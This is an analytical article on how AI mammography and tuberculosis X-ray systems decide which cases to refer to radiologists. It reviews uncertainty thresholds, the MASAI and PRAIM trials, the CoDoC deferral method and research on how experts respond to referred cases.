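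Some women may object to an AI recalling them. Under the hybrid rule, the model alone would be responsible for 19% of recalls, and Verboom notes that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AJMC reports that the researchers suggested letting the model decide only the exams it is certain are normal, with radiologists reading all the others. This would add little work, because the model's own recalls come to about 4.5 per 1,000 exams and would raise the radiologists' share from 61.9% to about 62.4%. But a radiologist who overruled a correct recall would remove some of the benefit that allowed the model to clear so many exams.

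### Cancer risk and uncertainty are different thresholds

Many screening systems sort exams by cancer risk instead of the model's uncertainty. The two approaches treat exams with low scores similarly. A score of 0.03 means that the risk is low and the model is confident, so either rule would reduce human reading.

Risk rules and uncertainty rules treat high-scoring exams differently. An exam with a score of 0.96 has a very high risk of cancer, so a risk rule gives it more human attention, for example by assigning two radiologists instead of one. An uncertainty rule that refers exams scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the same exam to the model. That uncertainty rule sends an exam with a score of 0.60 to a radiologist, while a risk rule gives it extra attention only if the score is above the rule's cut-off.

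Risk rules and uncertainty rules also differ in how they affect the share of cancers among the exams radiologists read. A risk rule concentrates cancers in the exams that receive the most reading. In the Dutch test of an uncertainty rule, the uncertain exams contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000 and the certain ones 9.8, so radiologists would have seen cancers about as often as before. Leibig and colleagues likewise report that cancer was about as common among the referred exams as in the screening population.

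A screening programme can use a risk score to define an uncertainty rule with two cut-offs, or a triage rule with a single cut-off in which every exam still has a human reader. Interpreting a trial therefore requires knowing both how the system sorted exams and who made the final decision.

### What programmes have tested in live screening

The strongest evidence from live screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammography screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. According to Lund University, the AI system assigned exams to one or two radiologists based on their cancer risk scores and marked suspicious findings on the images. At least one radiologist therefore read every exam, and the system never decided a case alone, even when its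 confidence was high.

The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard double reading group. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers, which appear after a clear result. NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* reports 82 interval cancers over two years in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

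The difference of 11 cancers, which news reports described as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance, because random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 with counts of this size. The trial supports a finding of non-inferiority, meaning that the interval cancer rate with AI was not worse by more than the margin set for the trial.

The results at screening were clearer. Radiologists with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers in their group, a sensitivity of 80.5%, while standard double reading found 262 of 355, or 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*. The trial cannot separate the effect of the risk-based sorting from that of the marks on the images. If the marks helped radiologists notice cancers, a referral system that hides the model's output from them would not provide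 that benefit.

MASAI reduced the number of readings by 44%, more than the 38% in the Dutch simulation, even though a radiologist read every exam. It did this by giving most exams one reading instead of two. A single reading for every exam would save 50%, so a programme can save more than that only by leaving some exams unread by a radiologist. In countries that already use single reading, any reduction means that radiologists don't read some women's exams.

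According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial's main limitations were that it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said the results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI.

Germany's PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is closer to the referral rule that Leibig and colleagues simulated. It used software from the same company, with two cut-offs on the cancer score. The software labelled some exams as normal and showed a warning if a radiologist was about to clear an exam it had scored as highly suspicious. But radiologists still read all the exams and could reject either suggestion.

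PRAIM covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, about 260,000 of whom had AI-supported screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each exam, so the study was not randomised and the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not remove. The results support using the model's confident answers as advice, but they don't show what would happen if those answers were final.

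Other live studies have used AI as an additional reader or as a replacement for one of two readers. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a Hungarian project in which an AI system checked exams that two radiologists had already cleared. This raised the number of cancers found by 5% to 13%, with a modest rise in recalls, but it added work. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone was non-inferior to double reading in that study, but it read every exam and had no rule for referring uncertain ones.

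In recommendations set out by Schiaffino and colleagues, the European Society of Breast Imaging treats AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explanation. The society says AI could potentially replace one of two readers, at least in part, but that the best way to use it is still unknown. It also calls for monitoring of recalls, biopsies and detected cancers in any programme that introduces AI. Autonomous referral would also need a check for missed cancers among the women the model clears. These women have no biopsy and no radiologist reads their exams, so a missed cancer is found only through symptoms, a later screening exam or a deliberate review of cleared cases.

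## What did a learned deferral system add on screening data?

The cut-offs in the German and Dutch simulations came from trying many pairs on past exams. CoDoC, which uses only the model's score to decide referrals, instead estimates how the model and the clinicians compare at each score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it on mammograms from England and the United States and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022).

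### How CoDoC chooses which scores to refer

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model as it is, because regulation or a manufacturer's property rights may prevent a hospital from altering a model it has bought. The designer chooses the model's operating point θ and a weight λ between 0 and 1 that balances the two kinds of accuracy. The aim is to maximise

λ · sensitivity + (1 − λ) · specificity

for the model and clinician together. CoDoC sorts the tuning cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician called the case positive. It then estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group.

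These four distributions are enough to calculate what referral would change at any score *z*. Below θ the model's answer is "healthy", so referral matters only if the clinician would call the case positive. That raises sensitivity if the patient has the disease and lowers specificity if she doesn't. The weighted advantage of referral is therefore

λ · P(*z*, clinician positive | disease) − (1 − λ) · P(*z*, clinician positive | healthy).

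Above θ the model's answer is "disease", so referral matters only if the clinician would call the case negative, and the advantage is

(1 − λ) · P(*z*, clinician negative | healthy) − λ · P(*z*, clinician negative | disease).

CoDoC refers a case when the advantage at its score is positive. An invented tuning set of 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, with θ and λ both set to 0.5, illustrates the arithmetic.

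| Model's score | Cancers (recalled by radiologist) | Healthy women (recalled by radiologist) | Referral changes sensitivity by | Referral changes specificity by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.02 | 2 (1) | 6,000 (300) | +1.0 points | −3.0 points | Keep |
| About 0.30 | 6 (4) | 500 (30) | +4.0 points | −0.3 points | Refer |
| About 0.60 | 5 (4) | 200 (40) | −1.0 points | +1.6 points | Refer |
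| About 0.97 | 30 (27) | 20 (5) | −3.0 points | +0.15 points | Keep |

With equal weights, one missed cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms here, because there are 100 times as many healthy women as women with cancer. If the designer raises λ to 0.7, the model also keeps the exams that score about 0.60, because the extra cancer the radiologist would miss now outweighs the 160 false alarms the radiologist would prevent.

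Since the clinician's advantage depends only on the score, CoDoC always refers cases whose scores fall within one or more bands. It is thus a threshold rule whose cut-offs take account of the clinician's average accuracy at each score. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) lists it among the methods that use uncertainty rather than learned deferral. Unlike a plain uncertainty threshold, CoDoC can use a band that is not centred on a score of 0.5, and it can use several bands if the clinician has an advantage in separate ranges of scores. It also does not assume, as the earlier calculation of referral bands from the German figures did, that a radiologist has the same sensitivity and specificity at every score.

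### Why the fitted curves are smooth

A search for the best cut-offs often finds many that are equally good. Suppose the lowest-scoring tuning case that only the radiologist got right scores 0.12, and the nearest case below it that only the model got right scores 0.05. Every lower cut-off between 0.05 and 0.12 then gives the same accuracy on the tuning set. But a cut-off near 0.05 could send radiologists thousands more exams a year than one near 0.12, including any cancer that scores 0.08.

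CoDoC avoids this tie by smoothing. It replaces each tuning case with a small hump centred on its score and adds up the humps in each group, a method called kernel density estimation. The advantage then changes gradually with the score and crosses zero at definite points, which become the cut-offs. Very narrow humps turn the method back into a search on the raw data, while very wide ones blur real differences between scores. Dvijotham and colleagues chose the width by testing candidate rules on a separate validation set.

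### English mammograms

The English test set contained 25,856 women, a random tenth of those screened at two centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months of the exam. English women attend screening every three years, so the follow-up was long enough to include interval cancers and cancers found at the next round. This means the model can be credited for finding cancers that both readers missed, which was not possible with the German records. It also makes everyone's sensitivity look lower than it does in the German data. The tuning data came from the same English collection and contained 60,755 cases, 1,198 of them with cancer. The researchers fitted the rule on a fifth of these cases and used the rest for validation.

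They simulated referral to the first reader alone and to the full English procedure, in which a second radiologist reads the exam knowing the first one's opinion and a third may arbitrate. For each arrangement, they tuned one version for sensitivity and one for specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
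| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row shows the strongest result. Compared with double reading of every exam, this version would have found about 3 more cancers in the test set and raised about 200 fewer false alarms. Readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, so the model decided roughly two thirds of the exams by itself.

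The version tuned for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as non-inferior because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is wide for screening, since five points of specificity in this test set would be almost 1,300 false alarms and five points of sensitivity about 21 cancers.

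The margin matters most for the claim that CoDoC was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. That claim is about the version that refers to the first reader and is tuned for specificity. Its sensitivity was 3.2 points below that of double reading, so it would have missed about 13 more cancers and raised about 100 fewer false alarms. A programme that considers a missed cancer worse than eight false alarms would still find double reading more accurate. The saving in radiologists' time might justify the missed cancers, but it would not make CoDoC more accurate. The researchers' chart of the mammography results also shows only the versions of CoDoC that improved significantly on both the model and the clinicians, which favours versions that happened to do well on the test set.

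The most widely quoted result is a 25% reduction in false positives with no loss of detected cancers. In the table, false positives fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a reduction of about 21%, so the 25% probably describes a slightly different setting of the rule. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that the reduction came "without missing any true positives", but the comparison is between totals, so CoDoC and the radiologists may have found equal numbers of cancers in partly different women.

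### American mammograms

One test used 7,074 single-read exams from NYU Langone Health and a diagnostic model from a different developer. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while a radiologist read fewer than half of the exams. The model alone had a sensitivity of only 86.7% and a specificity of only 70.0%.

The evidence on sensitivity is limited because the test set contained few cancers. The NYU data included 61 exams with malignant lesions, split evenly between tuning and testing, and the reported percentages correspond to 30 cancers in the test set. CoDoC and the radiologists each found 29 of them, and the model alone found 26. A 95% confidence interval around 29 out of 30 runs from about 83% to nearly 100%.

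The definition of cancer also favoured the radiologists. An exam counted as positive only if a biopsy within 120 days found cancer, and most biopsies happen because a radiologist suspected something. If a radiologist missed a cancer that was found a year later, the woman was recorded as healthy, and a model that flagged her was counted as raising a false alarm. This probably explains much of the gap between the American radiologists' 96.7% and the English readers' 67.6%. The specificity result is more reliable because it is based on about 7,000 women.

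At another American centre, whose data had not been used to train the diagnostic model, a deferral rule refitted to local cases raised sensitivity from the radiologists' 50.0% to 56.9% at one setting, or specificity from their 88.0% to 91.2% at another.

### CoDoC against a search for cut-offs

Beating radiologists and the model alone shows that referral works, but not that CoDoC's method of estimating the advantage was necessary. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore also compared that method with the threshold search that Leibig and colleagues had used.

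With the large tuning sets from England and Bangladesh, the two methods gave nearly identical results. CoDoC did better on new data only for the NYU exams, where the tuning set was small. Dvijotham and colleagues describe that set as having fewer than 1,000 samples, but elsewhere as having 7,074 exams, including 26 cancers. The small number of cancers probably explains the difference better than the size of the set. Thousands of exams from healthy women provide little information about where to set the cut-offs to avoid missing cancers, and with only 26 cancers, one unusual case can easily determine where a search places a cut-off.

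Smoothing may plausibly help, but the evidence comes from one dataset with about 30 cancers for testing. On the larger datasets, the gains over radiologists came from choosing good cut-offs, and a simpler method found equally good ones. Neither method's results show how a plain uncertainty threshold would have performed, because both methods use the radiologists' past opinions.

Dvijotham and Cemgil wanted a system that could learn from a few hundred examples. At the rate of cancer in the NYU tuning set, 300 ordinary screening exams would contain about one cancer, which is too few for any method. A hospital could add past cancers from its records. The higher share of cancers wouldn't distort CoDoC's distributions, because they describe diseased and healthy patients separately. But the added cases would still have to be representative. If they were mostly cancers that radiologists had found,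 the rule would overestimate the radiologists' accuracy.

### Tuberculosis screening in Dhaka

Tuberculosis screening often uses a chest X-ray to decide who needs Xpert, a laboratory test that detects the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. The Dhaka data covered 23,954 people aged 15 or over who attended three screening centres between May 2014 and October 2016. Everyone had an Xpert test regardless of their X-ray result, so the records include the infections that radiologists would have missed. Testing everyone avoids the main weakness of the NYU data, although sputum culture would have been a stricter standard.

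Radiologists and five commercial AI systems assessed the X-rays independently. For each AI system, the researchers fitted a separate version of CoDoC using data from half of the people and tested it on the other half. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| AI system | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with CoDoC | Specificity alone | Specificity with CoDoC |
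|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC sent about one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist, which significantly improved specificity without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Screening avoided 5.2%, 3.3% and 9.5% more Xpert tests.

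Dvijotham and colleagues found no improvement for the two strongest systems. Specificity also rose by nearly 3 points, but sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points, several times as much as for manufacturer 2. A hospital can trade sensitivity for specificity by raising the model's operating point, without involving radiologists.

Models with almost the same average accuracy can gain different amounts from referral. The models from Manufacturers 2 and 3 were almost equal in accuracy to each other and to the radiologists, yet CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 percentage points for one and 5.0 for the other. The gain depends on whether the model's errors are concentrated at particular scores and whether radiologists do better on the X-rays with those scores. A hospital can find this out only by comparing the model with radiologists on its own past cases.

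### How much a score can reveal

CoDoC might have failed on the two strongest systems because it was too simple or had too little data. To test this, the researchers allowed the rule up to ten separate bands and fitted it directly to the test set. A rule fitted this way can fit chance patterns in the test cases, so its accuracy is, if anything, higher than any score-based rule could achieve in use. Even this rule was barely better than the model alone for the two strongest systems. It was clearly better for the other three, and CoDoC had achieved some of that improvement.

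A hospital with a tuning set can run the same test before it introduces referral. If the most flexible rule the data allow barely improves on the model, more past cases won't help. A large improvement is less informative, because some of it may come from fitting chance patterns.

The ceiling applies only to rules based solely on the score, so Dvijotham and colleagues go too far when they conclude in their abstract that no deferral strategy could have significantly improved the two strongest systems. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the X-rays with a certain score, whatever the patient's age (these figures are invented). The radiologist is right on 95% of those from younger patients and 45% of those from older patients, who may have scars that resemble active disease. If the two groups are the same size, her average is also 70%, and a rule that uses only the score gains nothing from referral.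 A rule that also used the patient's age could refer only the younger patients and reach 82.5%.

This problem occurred in the English mammograms. For women over 70, the model alone had significantly lower specificity than the radiologist. CoDoC referred more of these women than of younger ones, even though it had no information about age, presumably because their exams more often received scores inside the referral band. Referring them recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combination still did no better than the radiologist. A rule that took age into account could have used a wider band for older women.

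A referral rule that uses more than the score needs more data, because it must estimate the radiologist's errors separately for different kinds of patient. With 26 cancers, it is hard to estimate even one set of score distributions, and dividing the cancers by age would leave only a handful in each group. Using the score alone may sacrifice some accuracy, but it lets a hospital fit the rule with few cancers.

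### Evidence from other researchers

Google funded the CoDoC study, and most of its authors worked for the company and owned its stock. All the results are simulations on past cases, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". In the mammography tests, the researchers assumed that a radiologist would give the same opinion if the AI system sent her only the difficult exams, and that nobody would review the model's confident decisions.

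By October 2026, no independent replication or clinical trial of CoDoC appears to have been published. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey that presents CoDoC as an example of delegation, still relies on the original results. The code is public, but the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Repository for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians (CoDoC)* require researchers to request the mammography data by email and rule out any clinical use. Gilbert (2023) suggested in a commentary on the study, *Balancing human and AI roles in clinical imaging*, that combining AI with human expertise could be the best approach to imaging. She declared that she consults for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

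The study's abstract in *Nature Medicine* (2023) covers only breast cancer and tuberculosis, but a second abstract, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), also reports a test on lung cancer. On CT scans, the system produced 11% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity, with 93% less work for clinicians.

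Wundram and Baumgartner independently compared learned deferral with uncertainty thresholds on a different screening task, though they did not test CoDoC. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. One learned method used a loss with an extra "refer" class, and the other added a small network to select cases for referral from the outputs of several classifiers. For the threshold methods, they used five measures of uncertainty, ranging from the model's ordinary output probability to the disagreement between repeated runs.

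They judged each method by its balanced accuracy on the images it kept, which is the average of its accuracy on diseased eyes and on healthy ones. If a method refers the images that the model would get wrong, this figure should rise with the referral rate. It rose for three of the five uncertainty measures, including the simple output probability. For the two learned methods, it rose at first but started to fall at referral rates of about 15% and 40%. Monte Carlo dropout did worst of the uncertainty measures, with a steady fall in balanced accuracy.

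The learned methods were also hard to control. The referral rate depended on a cost set before training, so each new rate required training another network, and small changes in the cost caused large changes in the rate. Uncertainty thresholds can be changed without retraining, but the networks were so overconfident that most uncertainty values lay close to zero, and a tiny change in the threshold sometimes made the system refer every image.

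These results count against two ways of training a referral rule, but they don't show how useful data about the expert would be. Neither learned method received any expert's decisions, and the penalty for referral was the same for every image. Under these conditions, Chow's rule makes a threshold on the true probabilities optimal, so the learned methods could at best have matched a good threshold. Any advantage CoDoC has comes from data about the expert, which this experiment did not include.

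The measure of success didn't include the expert's diagnoses either. The second learned method referred mainly images of diseased eyes, which Wundram and Baumgartner describe as an unwanted shortcut. If it referred the glaucoma cases that the model would have recognised, the remaining glaucoma cases would be mostly ones the model misses, and balanced accuracy would fall. A specialist might still have diagnosed the referred patients correctly. The study doesn't show whether the model and specialist together would have done better or worse with this method than with a threshold.

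Live tests have so far concentrated on the diagnostic models. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography system in the English health service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and it detected a quarter of the interval cancers. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32%. The system then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without affecting anyone's care. It could operate in ordinary clinics, but its threshold needed recalibrating.

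The finding on interval cancers supports one assumption behind CoDoC, that a model can find cancers that radiologists overlook, but whether women would benefit depends on what happens after the model flags them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI system recalled some women whose cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next round. Radiologists overruled these recalls at arbitration, even though the AI had marked the right place in about half of them. CoDoC's simulation counts such recalls as successes because it treats the model's confident answers as final. A programme that let radiologists review those answers would lose some of the simulated gain in sensitivity.

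*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with 10 highly experienced radiologists on new patients in a population with a high rate of HIV. At a balanced threshold chosen in advance, the system was non-inferior to the radiologists on sensitivity and specificity. The Dhaka results suggest that score-based referral may add little to such a system, but the contrast between manufacturers 2 and 3 shows that similar average accuracy isn't enough to establish this.

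## Should the expert's own pattern of errors shape the rule?

A rule that ignores the expert may waste her time on cases where she does no better than the model, or add errors by sending her cases where she does worse. Using her past decisions should help if her errors follow patterns that a system can learn. The main objection is that records of those decisions are sparse and reflect a way of working that referral changes.

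### Predicting doctors' errors on retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues could measure human error image by image because many doctors had graded each photograph in their evaluation set. The doctors' error rate on an image was the share of individual grades that differed from the final grade, which several doctors had settled on after discussing the image. On about 5% of the images, doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err by this measure.

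A referral rule has to predict these differences on new images. The researchers trained two small neural networks for this, using features that the diagnostic network had extracted from each photograph. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about the image, and the other predicted whether the algorithm's answer would differ from the doctors' grades. Disagreement is easy to record because it requires no final diagnosis, but it is only a proxy for error, because doctors who all misread an image in the same way are recorded as agreeing.

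Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone gave a lower error rate than the doctors or the algorithm achieved separately. Ranking them by the difference between the two predictions lowered it further. The predictions also identified a larger set of images on which the algorithm made no errors, 44% of the dataset compared with 35%. A hospital could automate such a set even if it considered an algorithm's error much worse than a doctor's.

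The prediction about doctors may explain only part of this improvement. The second network estimated the algorithm's errors, probably better than the simple uncertainty measure did, and the error-free set depends only on those errors. Ranking cases by the second network alone would show how much the prediction about doctors added.

Ranking by measured rather than predicted error rates gave much larger gains, so the doctors and the algorithm differ in ways that the predicted rates mostly missed. But no real rule is likely to come close to this ideal. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a system that could fully describe every team member's behaviour could make the predictions itself. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a rule that could identify the algorithm's errors could correct them by reversing the answer.

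### Training a model around human errors

Human errors can also shape the model. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) compared joint training of the model and the rule for consulting a person with a fixed approach, which trains the model first. They scored both approaches by total loss, the loss from errors plus a penalty for each consultation.

They tested the approaches on two sets of recorded human answers. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers was treated as the correct answer. In CAMELYON16, a panel of pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The panel worked under realistic time pressure, while the pathologist who supplied the true labels had unlimited time.

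More than 68% of the panel's errors fell in a group that the researchers could identify from two image features and that contained 10% of the slides. The fixed model erred on 29% of the slides in this group and the joint model on none. The joint model made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect, but the total loss still fell by 2%.

A threshold on model uncertainty would miss this kind of pattern. However, only 127 slides in the dataset had panel answers, so the group contained about 13 slides, and the fixed model got about four of them wrong.

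The benefit of joint training depended on the model's capacity. For models that estimate how much a person's answer would improve the decision, Wilder and colleagues averaged the reduction in total loss over a range of consultation charges. For galaxies, the reduction was 38.9% with the simplest model and about 9% with larger ones. For slides, it was 4.5% with the simplest model and 0.03% with the largest, though the latter rose to 1.7% when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. Joint and separate training both used the recorded human answers, so these figures measure what joint training adds, not how either approach compares with a plain threshold.

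### When the model and the expert find the same cases hard

Cases that a model is uncertain about are often hard for people too. *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) quotes Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch simulation, as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found something similar when they asked participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

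Referral can still help despite this overlap, because its benefit depends on the difference in accuracy between the radiologist and the model. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy exams to 70% on hard ones. If a radiologist's accuracy falls from 96% to 85%, referring the hard exams raises accuracy on them by 15 percentage points, but if hers falls to 68%, referring them lowers it by 2. In the Dutch data, radiologists were more sensitive than the model on the uncertain exams at the same specificity, so referring those exams made sense.

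Overlap between the model's errors and the expert's limits how much a learned policy can improve on a threshold. For example, on 100 uncertain cases, the model might make 40 errors and the expert 25 (invented figures).

| Expert's errors on cases the model also gets wrong | Errors if the expert decides all 100 | Errors if each case goes to whoever is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 |
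| 0 | 25 | 0 |

A threshold that refers all 100 cases prevents 15 errors in every row. A rule based on perfect knowledge of the expert could prevent no more than that in the first row. In the last row, it could prevent another 25, but only if it could predict whether the AI or the expert would be right in each case.

The Serengeti data fall between these extremes. On the data used to choose the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of photographs and the model on 97.2%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised this to 99.4%. Both were therefore wrong on 0.6% of photographs, about five times the share expected if their errors were unrelated. But when one was wrong, the other was still usually right.

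### Sparse and noisy records

Expert decisions are scarce, especially on the rare cases that matter most in screening, and each one provides little evidence of the expert's accuracy. If a radiologist was right on 16 of 20 similar exams, her true accuracy on such exams could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the model's accuracy on them is 80%, 20 readings are too few to determine whether she or the model should decide.

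When data are scarce, designers can group cases coarsely, as CoDoC does by using only the model's score. They can also move the estimate for each group towards the expert's overall accuracy, adjusting it more for groups with fewer cases. If the records contain no reliable pattern, this produces something close to a threshold rule. Scarce data are therefore a reason to prefer simple rules, but not to ignore the expert altogether.

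A larger set of records won't help if the expert behaves differently once the system is in use. Equipment and staff change over time, and reading only difficult cases may be more tiring. Referral can also change how experts judge the cases they receive.

### How people respond to a referred case

Bondi and colleagues tested whether telling people about a referral affects their accuracy. They fitted a rule to past volunteer answers and model scores. The rule referred photographs whose scores fell within a single band, about 1% of the total. They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the referred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half.

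Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions. They were told the model's prediction, that the model had deferred, both, or neither. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told neither and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long participants spent on each one.

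Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy across the conditions from 60.2% to 57.8%. The harm came from photographs that the model had misclassified. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone reduced accuracy on these by 8.7 points, but raised it by only 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly. Participants already agreed with most of the model's correct answers, so they had more opportunity to change their minds when it was wrong. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure.

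In this experiment, showing the prediction raised accuracy on some photographs and lowered it on others, so records from before the change would give the wrong pattern of errors. If a message instead raised accuracy by the same amount on every case, the old records would still show which cases the expert handles relatively well, and only the cut-off would need to change.

These effects may not be the same size for radiologists. Most participants were not experts, and they saw photographs with and without the deferral message side by side. In a working referral system, every case the expert receives has been referred, so the message might soon lose its effect. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when told of the deferral, but their results differed in other respects. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the specific findings to hold across datasets and levels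 of expertise.

### How people respond to a higher share of disease

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer rarely find it. In North America, there are likely to be three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A referral rule can change that proportion among the exams a radiologist reads.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 exams with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 exams in one session, where half the exams showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the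 same cancers in the later session.

People also miss more targets in laboratory searches when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

False alarms, by contrast, fall when targets are rare, among both radiologists and non-experts, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an attempt to exploit this effect by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment the false alarm rate nearly tripled to 20%. They did not get better at telling images with targets from images without them. People seem mainly to become more willing to say "yes" when targets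 are common.

Such a shift can change which cases are worth referring. In the earlier example based on the German figures, where a missed cancer was ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best referral band ran from about 0.008 to 0.42. If referral raised the radiologist's sensitivity from 87.2% to 93% and lowered her specificity from 93.4% to 88%, the best band would run from about 0.013 to 0.56. Under the old cut-offs, she would still read exams scoring between 0.008 and 0.013, which the model should now clear, and would not read those scoring between 0.42 and 0.56, which should now go to her. The first mistake would probably affect more exams, since most women screened have a very low risk of cancer.

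The effect is probably smaller under most referral rules than in Evans and colleagues' study, which raised the share of cancers from under 1% to 50%. In the German and Dutch simulations, cancer was about as common among the referred exams as among all exams, because the model handled both confident positives and confident negatives itself. A rule that only clears low-risk exams raises the share more. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, the rule that cut the workload by 47% left 93% of the true positives for radiologists to read. If those proportions held in ordinary screening, cancer would be about 1.75 times as common among the exams left to read as among all exams. No experiment described here shows how much that increase alone would change a radiologist's decisions.

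### Why old readings can't reveal these changes

Most studies of referral simulate the expert by looking up her past decisions. Her simulated answer on an exam therefore stays the same regardless of the rule that referred it, the message that came with it or the other exams she read that day. Raghu and colleagues sampled at random from doctors' existing grades, and Wilder and colleagues used logged answers. The German, Dutch and CoDoC mammography results also come from recorded readings.

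A held-out test set can show that a policy has fitted chance patterns in the tuning set, but the simulation can't show whether referral makes radiologists more or less accurate. The readings in both sets were made before the system existed, so the simulated result would be the same either way.

The old readings sometimes come from conditions quite unlike the proposed use. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used readings from earlier reader studies, and about a quarter of the exams had cancer. Radiologists might well miss more cancers in ordinary screening. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* proposed that radiologists read a synthetic two-dimensional image of each low-risk exam instead of the full three-dimensional one. Nobody had read those synthetic images, so the researchers substituted readings of ordinary mammograms,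 and they acknowledge that this assumes the two kinds of image are equivalent.

The problem also affects simulations of threshold rules, but with a learned policy, designers use old readings to fit the policy as well as to measure its accuracy. Setting a plain threshold requires only a rough idea of the expert's average accuracy, so a change in her pattern of errors can make the rule's simulated accuracy wrong without making the rule obsolete.

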